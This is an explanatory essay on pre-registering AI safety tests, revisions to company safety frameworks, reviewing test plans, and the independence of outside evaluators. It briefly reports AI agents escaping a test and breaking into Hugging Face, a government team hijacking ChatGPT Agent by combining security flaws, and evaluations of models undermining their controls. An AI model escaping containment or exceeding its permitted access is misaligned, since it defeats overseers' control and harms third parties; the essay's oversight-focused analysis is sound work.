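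*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for documenting AI tests, with an entry for whether a test's developers registered its design before building it. Its researchers checked 635 benchmarks and found this entry filled in for none of them, according to the Manifund page. That figure covers only test design, so a company could still register a pass criterion before running somebody else's benchmark. It may also do so privately. One assurance firm told PRML's developer that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing.

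### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how they will test for them and what they will do if they find them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These documents are somewhat like a pre-registered plan for every future model, but each company can change its own framework.

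Anthropic changed its safety policy in February 2026, with version 3.0. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a serious argument for this. If one careful company stops and its less careful competitors don't, the dangerous models get built anyway and the careful company has less influence over what happens next. Companies also have ordinary reasons to revise a framework. They wrote the early versions before anyone had much experience measuring dangerous abilities, and it would be silly to keep a threshold that turned out to be based on the wrong measurement.

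The argument about competitors lets the promise lapse when it would matter most, because a company with a close rival is under the greatest pressure to pass its own model. A threshold fixed in advance is supposed to help people resist that pressure. Critics can also object to how companies announce such changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared each commitment across successive versions of these frameworks and checked whether a reader of each company's own account would learn what had changed.

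| | Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | OpenAI, Beta to version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments that changed materially | 86 | 42 |
| Weakened, removed or moved to another document | 56 | 30 |
| Strengthened | 4 | 2 |
| New | 26 | 10 |
| Changes the company's account identified | 28 | 18 |
| Changes it described only in general terms | 31 | 14 |
| Changes it left out | 27 | 10 |

Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that bound it alone, but it left out other changes, such as dropping a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. In the earlier version, OpenAI had promised to continue enabling outside research and government access. The new version kept only an optional clause on outside testing, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this. Google DeepMind loosened a threshold while announcing that it had "sharpened"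 its definitions. It had described one danger level for AI research as substantially faster progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024, and later removed both the number and the dates.

Across eight revisions at six companies, the companies' accounts of the changes failed to identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments and 52 percent of the strengthened ones, counting vague descriptions as failures. Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write these accounts may be more eager to describe what they added.

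The counts are rough. Zhu did the coding with the help of Anthropic's own Claude models, and no second person checked it independently. The models often gave different answers on whether a company had identified a change or only described it in general terms. The method also counts a trivial weakening the same as the loss of a promise to pause. But the weakened commitments outnumber the strengthened ones by about 14 to 1 at Anthropic and 15 to 1 at OpenAI, which is too lopsided for a few coding errors to explain.

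Publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit would prevent hidden changes. Anthropic has done this for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European code of practice requires a list of how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both with a vague summary, and proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction.

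That would make changes visible without limiting when a company can make them. A useful further rule would hold each model to the version in force when its testing starts until the verdict is reached. Suppose the limit is 20 percent on a set of break-in tasks and the model scores 24. The company could still raise the limit to 30, but only for later models, and it would have to treat this one as dangerous. But a company can usually guess that its next model will score higher and raise the limit before testing starts, which only someone outside the company can prevent.

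### Registering a weak test

Celotex could have pre-registered its fire test, with the fireproof strips in the drawings, and the wall would still have passed. Pre-registration keeps people from changing the pass criteria after they see the result, but it doesn't make the criteria good. A "pre-registered" badge could even make a poor test look better than it is.

Publishing the test plan in advance lets critics object to it before the result is known. An engineer who saw strips of fireproof board by the thermometers in a drawing would have asked what they were for. Some scientific journals go further and review the plan before the researchers collect any data, under a system called Registered Reports.

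The testers can also include in the plan how often the test catches a system they know to be bad, which exposes a weak test. For brakes, they could fit worn pads to one car and see whether it fails. For AI models, Kaur recommends first trying the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and estimating how often the test flags a harmless one. Suppose a team of attackers gets harmful output from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it gets none from a new model, that result is 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one, a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1. A team that succeeds with 90 percent of dangerous models and 85 percent of acceptable ones sounds just as skilled, but the ratio for its failure is only 0.15/0.10, or 1.5.

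For very rare harms, testers may have to admit in the plan that the test can't support the claim. Kaur calculates that if testers have to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 from half that rate, even 100,000 clean trials can't double the odds of safety. Writing down the claim and the number of trials together makes this obvious before anyone spends money on the test.

### When something unexpected turns up

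Suppose the brakes stop the car within 60 metres all 300 times, but after the last stop the driver notices smoke coming from a wheel. The pass criterion doesn't mention smoke, so a tester who followed the plan rigidly would report a pass, which would be absurd.

In reply to this kind of objection, Carro and colleagues argue that registering a plan only shows which decisions came first, and that people can still explore or depart from it. That is right, but a safety test ends in a verdict, so the plan should also include a rule for surprises. A sensible rule is that an unplanned finding can suspend a pass but can't overturn a fail. If a car passes but gives off smoke, the smoke is a reason to hold it back and investigate. If a car fails and someone suggests that the driver was tired, that is a reason to run a new registered test, but the fail stands until then.

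This rule deliberately favours caution, since a false pass usually does far more harm than a false fail. Somebody who wanted to block a product could abuse the rule by raising one suspicion after another, so the plan should also give the testers a deadline for confirming each suspicion with a separate test.

Plans also change for mundane reasons, such as a broken script. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a pre-registered audit of how researchers rank prediction models, logged 147 amendments. The researchers disclosed those that affected a hypothesis at the point where they mattered. Logging amendments is far better than making them silently, but few readers will work through 147 entries. Even PRML's developer has changed his own criteria. He had promised to stop expanding the project if it failed a test of demand by 1 December 2026, then moved the deadline to 1 February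 2027 and added another way to pass. He posted a correction disclosing the changes, so anyone can judge whether his reasons were good.

### Companies that train for the test

The more precisely testers publish a test, the easier it is to prepare for. A brake maker who knows the limit is 60 metres will build brakes that stop a car within 60 metres, which drivers want too. But if he also knows which 300 stretches of road the testers will use, he could tune the brakes to those roads, which helps drivers less. Similarly, an AI developer who knows the exact tasks can train a model to do well on them and neglect everything else.

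*Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues from Stanford and Harvard, proposes keeping the test tasks private and drawing them at random. They model a game between an evaluator, who wants AI systems to do well on everything that matters to society, and a developer, who wants a high score. Neither knows every task that matters, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't.

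Suppose a developer sells a model in ten languages, but the evaluator has safety tests for only four. If she publishes the four, the developer gains nothing by making the model safe in the other six. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome when it leaves out tasks that matter. If she instead keeps her list secret and draws one task at random, the developer has to prepare for every language he thinks she might test, which could be all ten.

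The method therefore works partly because the developer overestimates the evaluator. If he correctly guesses that she has only four languages, he'll prepare for those four. The proof shows that the loss to society is limited by the gap between what the developer believes about the test and what matters, and evaluators can't easily measure those beliefs.

A single random task also gives a very noisy score. Using more tasks reduces the noise but shows the developer more of them. In the model, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to *n*/(*n* + *N*), where *n* is the number of tasks the developer has seen and *N* is the number that exist. With 400 tasks and 8 revealed in each round, this fraction is 17 percent after 10 rounds and 50 percent after 50. The evaluator therefore has to keep adding tasks where her test has gaps, for instance by following up on failures that users report.

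Truong and colleagues tried this in a simulation based on 48 AI systems' results on a large set of exam questions. Without new tasks, the developer's choices drifted steadily away from what society needed, but with new tasks the drift peaked and then shrank. The worst combination was to reveal many tasks and rarely update them, which the researchers say many benchmarks do by default. The simulation shows that the idea is coherent, but no real company took part, so how developers would respond is still unknown.

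Outsiders can't check the tasks in a private test, so an evaluator could drop the ones a favoured company fails. But she can commit to the rules while keeping the tasks secret. Before the test, she could publish the claim, the threshold, the number of tasks and the stopping rule, along with a hash of the full pool of tasks and the method for drawing from it. Afterwards, she could show the pool to an auditor, who would check that it matched the hash and that she had used the tasks the draw selected. The developer would know what counts as a pass without knowing which tasks to prepare for.

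## Reviewing the test plan before the test

A registered test plan can still be weak, so someone has to check it for ways an unsafe system could pass. A reviewer who finds a flaw before the test may be able to correct the plan in an afternoon. After the test, a correction means running it again, and everyone already knows the result that a rerun could overturn.

### Judging a method without its results

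Knowing the result also changes how people judge a method. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 reviewers for a psychology journal to judge a made-up study. The study examined whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it, an effect that psychologists of the journal's school tended to deny. Every reviewer read the same description of the method, but Mahoney randomly gave some of them results that suited their views and others the opposite results.

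On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the method an average of 4.2 when the results were welcome and 2.4 when they were unwelcome. The paper also mistakenly said, because of a typing error, that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three. Of the reviewers with unwelcome results, 71 percent pointed this out, compared with 25 percent of those with welcome results. These percentages are rough because each group had only about 13 people. But a trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), had a similar outcome. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in a paper with a positive finding and 0.85 in an otherwise identical paper that found no difference. A later study, described in Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results*, also found a preference for positive results, though not a huge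 one.

A third group of Mahoney's reviewers saw no results, like someone who reads a test plan before the test. They had nothing to excuse or attack, but only 36 percent of them noticed the error. Hiding the results makes reviewers fairer but not more careful. The reviewers who disliked what they read were the most careful. A reviewer of a test plan can gain some of their motivation by supposing that the system has passed and then killed someone, and asking how that could have happened.

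A reviewer who sees the plan before the test may still hope for a pass and approve an easy test. But it's harder to invent excuses for a failure that hasn't happened yet. Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, relied on this when they edited a journal issue of repeated psychology experiments. They invited the original researchers to review the plans for repeating their work. The original researchers had the most to lose from a failed repeat, so they had a strong reason to point out flaws beforehand. If they demanded too many special conditions, they would be admitting that their original finding held only under those conditions.

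A safety tester could treat the maker the same way. If Kingspan's managers had agreed in advance which walls were a fair test of K15, they could not so easily have blamed the rest of the wall after each failure.

### Questions to ask about a plan

Suppose a company wants to show that its delivery drone always gets home before the battery runs out. It plans 60 flights from its own airfield in July, each with a new battery, and will cancel any flight if the wind is above 15 km/h. The drone passes if its own gauge shows at least 10 percent charge after every landing. The company has registered the plan so that nobody can move the threshold later, but a reviewer could still find many problems with it.

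| Question | Answer for this plan | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| What would a pass show? | The drone gets home on calm summer days with a new battery | Claim only that, or test more conditions |
| If the drone were unsafe in the cold, would this test show it? | No, because every flight is in July | Fly in winter too |
| If it were unsafe with old batteries, would this test show it? | No | Use some batteries that have had 300 charges |
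| If the gauge read too high, would this test show it? | Only if a drone came down early | Measure the charge with a separate meter |
| Could a safe drone fail? | Yes, if the pilot makes a long detour | Fix the route |
| What would the company blame for a failure? | Probably the pilot or a faulty battery | Decide now what counts as either |
| Are there enough flights? | Sixty clean flights leave room for a failure rate of 5 percent | Fly more, or claim less |

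The most important question is whether the test would catch a design that is unsafe in a particular way, because more flights can't make up for a test that wouldn't. If half of all unsafe drone designs are unsafe only in the cold, at least half of the unsafe designs will pass a test in July. A safe design is then at most twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one (a likelihood ratio of 2), even after 6,000 flights.

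The reviewer also has to ask about combinations of conditions. Suppose the trip uses 60 percent of a new battery's charge, or 75 percent in a headwind, and cold and age each cut what a battery can deliver by a fifth. With any one of these, the drone lands with at least 20 percent left. With any two, it lands with 5 percent or less, and with all three it runs out of charge before it gets home. The drone would therefore pass every test if the company added separate flights for cold, age and wind.

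The gauge could make even some of the combinations look safe. Suppose it subtracts the charge the drone has used from what a new, warm battery holds. After a calm flight with a cold, old battery, it would show 40 percent when only 4 percent was left. If a reviewer moved the flights to winter but kept the gauge, the drone would still appear to pass easily.

Reviewers can also ask whether any part of the plan could systematically favour the maker. RAND, a research institute, asked a similar question when it had a finished paper reviewed, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It told the reviewers that some of the researchers worked for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, and asked whether any feature of the method could systematically favour those companies. In the drone plan, the month, the new batteries, the wind limit and the gauge all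 favour the maker. Each choice may have an innocent reason, but the reviewer should ask why all four favour the same side.

### Journals that accept a study on its plan

According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, over 300 scientific journals now offer Registered Reports, a format that began in 2013 and in which the journal reviews a study's plan in advance. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

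Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary papers. They found support for the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers, figures that *Preregistration in practice* also gives. The 96 percent is suspicious on its own, because even a good study often has a 10 or 20 percent chance of missing a real effect. Researchers whose hypotheses were all true would still fail to find support more than 4 percent of the time. Journals or researchers must be leaving out many failures.

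Part of the gap could have other causes. Researchers who know that a journal will publish their work may test riskier hypotheses. Researchers who choose the format may already be more careful. Some Registered Reports repeat earlier studies that people had doubted. Nosek and Lakens mention reviewers who thought a repeat was unimportant because insiders knew the original result was shaky.

Parapsychology, which studies telepathy and similar claims, offers a rough check on the idea that preregistered hypotheses find less support because they are riskier. If telepathy doesn't exist, all hypotheses that predict it are equally false, so researchers can't choose riskier ones. *Study preregistration* found significant support for 16 percent of preregistered hypotheses in this field and 47 percent of the others. An earlier analysis found support for 8 and 28 percent, respectively. Unless some of the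 effects are real, riskier hypotheses can't explain these gaps, but the gaps could still arise because researchers who preregister are more careful.

It's also unclear how much the review adds to preregistration. Two other comparisons in psychology grouped Registered Reports with studies that were only preregistered. In the first, 64 percent of this group's results were positive, against 79 percent in the comparison group. In the second, the shares were 48 and 66 percent. These gaps are much smaller than the one Scheel and colleagues found, which suggests that the review and the promise to publish have an effect beyond that of preregistration. But the comparisons used different samples, and one of them found effects of similar size in Registered Reports and studies that were only preregistered.

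The plans themselves do seem better. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the Registered Reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. In half of the pairs, the two papers shared a lead researcher or a journal, so the difference probably isn't only because more careful researchers choose Registered Reports.

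A psychology journal can review a study's plan and promise to publish the paper even if the hypothesis fails. Safety testers can have their plans reviewed in the same way, but a company whose drone fails the test still can't sell it. The company therefore has a reason to want an easy plan and to depart from it later, so reviewing the plan will probably achieve less in safety testing than it has in psychology.

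### What twelve testers said

Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed twelve software testers about what leads them to follow the specification or to go beyond it. Among the influences they identified, experience and having project team members review the set of tests both led testers to go beyond the specification. They suggest such reviews to counter confirmation bias, along with dividing the tests among several people who think differently.

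Twelve interviews can suggest ideas like these but can't show how well they work. Even if the twelve people had been a random sample and had all recommended reviews, as many as 22 percent of testers might disagree. The sample wasn't random, since all twelve worked in a single context, where separate teams did the testing. With only twelve people interviewed, some of the twenty influences may rest on a few remarks.

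Testers may also be wrong about what influences them, because people are often unaware of their own confirmation bias. The testers thought experience helped, but Calikli and Bener found that it made no difference on logic puzzles. To find out whether reviews help, researchers could have colleagues review a random half of a company's test plans, then count the tests beyond the specification in each plan and the faults those tests found.

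### Writing the doubts into the safety case

A reviewer's doubts are easily lost if they stay in her head or in an email. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that all safety engineers question their own arguments but often deal with these doubts only implicitly. Some methods include the doubts in the safety case as "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. In eliminative argumentation, engineers gain confidence in a claim by removing its defeaters one at a time.

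*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeaters. The examples below apply them to the claim that the drone always gets home.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | With a cold, old battery and a headwind, the drone comes down early |
| Undermining | The evidence | The gauge shows charge that a cold battery can't deliver |
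| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | All 60 flights in July could go well even if the drone fails in January |

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks engineers to search systematically for defeaters and to build counter-cases, which argue against the safety case. Building a counter-case means trying to show that the system is unsafe, which is what Leveson wants engineers to do. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), engineers using this method must either refute each defeater or accept it as a "residual doubt". The safety case isn't complete until they have dealt with all of them.

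The drone's engineers could write down that they doubt the gauge because it assumes every battery is new and warm. They could then plan to drain ten new batteries at −5 °C through a separate meter, and agree to count the doubt as refuted if the gauge never shows more than 3 percent when a battery is empty.

The gauge shows 20 percent, so the doubt stands and the engineers can't use that gauge in the test. They fit one that allows for temperature and try again. This time it shows 2 percent, which refutes the doubt for new batteries at −5 °C. The new gauge might still be wrong for old batteries, so the engineers add that as a new defeater with its own check. Their cold chamber can't go below −10 °C, so they accept what happens below that as a residual doubt and forbid flights in colder weather.

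*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) presents actively searching for defeaters as a way to reduce confirmation bias. This is plausible, because Lord and colleagues found that people judged studies more fairly when they imagined the opposite result. An experiment comparing engineering teams that used the method with teams that didn't would provide better evidence.

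The completeness rule would have helped with the Nimrod, because under it no one could have called the safety case finished while 40 percent of its hazards were "Open". But a hurried team could have labelled the fatal hazard a "residual doubt" as easily as the ministry's team labelled it "Tolerable".

Engineers can also fill the list with objections nobody takes seriously. If they raise 30 feeble doubts and refute them all, the safety case looks thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording the reason for each one, the assumptions behind it and how serious it would be. The reasons matter most when engineers dismiss a defeater, because a reviewer can then check whether they were right to. The reviewer could also ask how many of the defeaters led to a change in the design or the test. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language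 models to suggest defeaters, which might turn up doubts the engineers had missed but would also make it very easy to pad the list.

### Declaring the assumptions behind an AI test

Tests of AI models often depend on assumptions that the test plan doesn't mention. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them. For tests of an existing model, they list three:

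- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could do harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous things those tasks stand for.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

They list seven more for predictions about future models, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them.

The assumption about the test tasks shows why it helps to write assumptions down. Suppose a model can't exploit a flaw in a practice server, and the developer concludes that it can't break into a company's network. That follows only if there is no easier way in, and a model that is bad at finding software flaws might still persuade an employee to give it a password. If the developer has to write down "the model can't get in without exploiting a flaw", a reviewer can see that assumption and challenge it.

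Under the proposal, outside experts would judge the developer's reasons, and development would have to stop if the reasons were inadequate or the tests revealed too much danger. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend the assumptions about people who misuse a model, because testers can study what attackers do and give themselves better access to the model than attackers have. They currently see no way to justify some of the assumptions about models that act on their own, because such models might find methods no human has thought of.

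A developer could fairly object that a rule nobody can satisfy amounts to a ban. Barnett and Thiergart seem willing to accept that for high-risk systems. But regulators without the power to stop development could adopt part of the proposal. A developer that can't defend its assumptions could still publish its results, as long as it didn't claim that they showed anything beyond the specific tests.

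### Reviewers who don't object

Review fails if the reviewers share the assumptions of the people who wrote the plan. In Mahoney's experiment, a reviewer who saw no results had a 36 percent chance of noticing the error. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three independent reviewers would notice it is about 73 percent. But if all three believe that drone gauges are reliable, they are no more likely than one reviewer to question the gauge.

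Mahoney's reviewers agreed little better than chance when they rated the method. Their agreement score was 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement, although they had expected about 0.7. This is a good reason to have several reviewers rather than one, preferably from different backgrounds.

A reviewer may also see the problem and keep quiet. If someone on the drone team asks for winter flights in July, she may delay the launch by half a year, and her colleagues may blame her. The reviews that Salman and colleagues recommend rely on people in this position. A reviewer from another project would find it easier to object, though she would know less about the drone.

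Some organisations deal with reluctance by appointing a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the group. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that this works well. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation someone should get. Each participant learned that two others agreed with them on a low sum, while in some conditions a third argued for a high one. Some participants thought he meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments in both cases, but when participants knew he was playing a role, he seemed mainly to make them think of more support for their own view.

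*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a further experiment comparing the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Sincere dissenters again did better than devil's advocates. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that someone who really disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that a challenge to a unanimous group frees its members even when the challenger is wrong.

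Appointed critics can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate two opposing plans. The study compared two formal methods and included no sincere dissenters, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth. Its result matters here because much of a test plan's quality depends on good assumptions. If the drone company has an engineer who argued against this battery from the start, she is probably the best reviewer, but otherwise an appointed critic is better than none.

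Even a sincere and outspoken reviewer may have no power to stop the test. The company can acknowledge her objections, change the wording and still fly in July. The company would find it harder to ignore her if testing couldn't start without her signature, or if it had to publish each objection with its reason for rejecting it.

### An outside review of OpenAI's plan

In 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, outside reviewers examined its plan for testing the model. Anyone can download and retrain gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could make it dangerous in biology or hacking. It planned to find out by retraining the model for those purposes itself. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, reports that they examined a draft of the method, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model, o4-mini. OpenAI then took their advice into account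 when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considered one of the urgent recommendations only partly met. OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of the six for further tests.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert level on the other three of the four biology tests, so a new model's danger rating might depend heavily on ProtocolQA. After the review, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version because the old one had overstated their performance, and this made the models look safer. But OpenAI also added training on biology procedures with deliberate errors, which made a low danger rating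 harder to get because the retrained model was more likely to score well.

In the urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly met, METR asked for clear rules on when a model's abilities count as "High", the level at which OpenAI treats them as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could therefore help improve the test but couldn't check which results would count as a fail.

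OpenAI also set the limits of the review. It considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether releasing the model was wise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company asked for a review because few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such experiments. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting recommendations and hopes to use such reviews more widely. It made the final judgement on the testing internally, through a review by its Safety Advisory Group, according to the gpt-oss model card.

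METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models, but it accepts that this is difficult when new tests keep appearing. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

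## Who tests AI systems, and on what terms

OpenAI doesn't own METR, but it set the limits of METR's review of the gpt-oss-120b test plan. An evaluator can therefore be independent of a company in some ways but not others. How much confidence a pass deserves depends partly on who chose the evaluator, who paid, who decided what to test, what the evaluator could see, who decided what to publish, and who could end the arrangement.

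### Six questions about independence

An honest evaluator can still give a false pass if the company controls any one of the test's scope, the evaluator's access, or when the arrangement ends. A company that sets the scope can leave out the ability it is worried about. If it controls access, it can withhold the records that would show a problem. If it can end the arrangement at any time, the evaluator may soften one report to be invited to write the next.

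A company that controls which reports are published can make an unsafe model look safe, even if the evaluators are honest. Suppose four evaluators each independently have a 50 percent chance of finding the fault in an unsafe model. The chance that all four reports are clean is about 6 percent if all must be published, but a company that can choose among them has about a 94 percent chance of having at least one clean report to publish.

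The table gives typical answers for the three most common arrangements.

| Question | Company's own testers | Invited evaluator | Government institute with a voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | The company | The company | The government, if the company agrees to take part |
| Who pays? | The company | The company, or the evaluator's donors | The government |
| Who sets the scope? | The company | Both, by negotiation | Both, by negotiation |
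| What can the tester see? | Potentially everything | What the company agrees to show | What the company agrees to show |
| Who decides what to publish? | The company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the agreement |
| Who can end it? | The company | Either side | Either side |

A company's own testers know the model best, but the company controls all six answers. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies design such tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should look for as many failures as possible. They add that teams of adult technical staff may overlook dangers to a child or a confused elderly person. Both claims are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often either problem leads to a false pass.

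Invited evaluators have more freedom. OpenAI says it has let outside teams use their own methods to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, those tests covered areas such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking. But OpenAI kept some control over what readers learned. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), it said it includes evaluators' findings in the reports it publishes with its models "where possible and relevant".

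An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of the group's past assessments, records that Apollo examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to provide any formal assessment. Publishing this was useful because readers might otherwise have assumed that Apollo had never examined the model or had found nothing wrong.

Government institutes don't need a company's money to test its systems, but under a voluntary agreement they still need its permission. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that a team from one such institute, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. The team first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, and it would have reported them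 as harmless if it had stopped there. After more work, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. It also gave the British institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. These examples come from OpenAI, which had no reason to publicise a collaboration that went badly, but they show that outsiders can find serious problems that a company's own staff missed.

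### Promises and dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a third researcher to investigate. Mother Jones reports that they had only two days at the company at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR took no payment from OpenAI, according to CNBC (2026).

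In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that companies used to call in outsiders only when a model was nearly ready for release. By then it was too late to catch misbehaviour during training or to watch how the company used the model internally.

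Anthropic began with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and gave the "importance and urgency" of starting as its reason. CNBC reports that Anthropic also said there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was talking to METR and other nonprofits about trials that the nonprofits would fund.

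At the end of September, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. It left most of the terms to the companies.

The following month OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated OpenAI's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

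The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing what the employees shared and what the rules allowed. But even a fair dismissal could make other employees more cautious, especially if they aren't sure what they may say. A written rule listing what staff can always tell an evaluator would protect them and make it easier for the company to show that someone had broken its policies.

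### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. It promised access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the agreements' terms.

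| Evaluator | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI could detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it may question |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
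| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The agreements give the evaluators some freedom. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and choose which experiments to do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo considered it essential that OpenAI let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

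Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

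Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a system for spotting misbehaviour was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo can confirm this from computer records, it can report it. If Apollo has only the engineer's word and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, and how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not how serious it was. This is better than not mentioning the gap, although a dangerous fault could still go unpublished.

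OpenAI may also withhold material because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. These can all be good reasons, but OpenAI decides when they apply, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has done so fairly.

Control over who is interviewed may matter more. Suppose 3 out of 100 engineers know that a safeguard often fails. An evaluator who interviews 20 engineers at random has about an even chance of meeting at least one of the three. If a manager picks the 20, the chance could be zero, even if he means well and picks the people who explain the system most clearly.

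Apollo can suggest people to interview, and OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't already approved (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). But if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo first, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee who wants to report a problem without her manager knowing is unlikely to accept that, particularly after the October dismissals.

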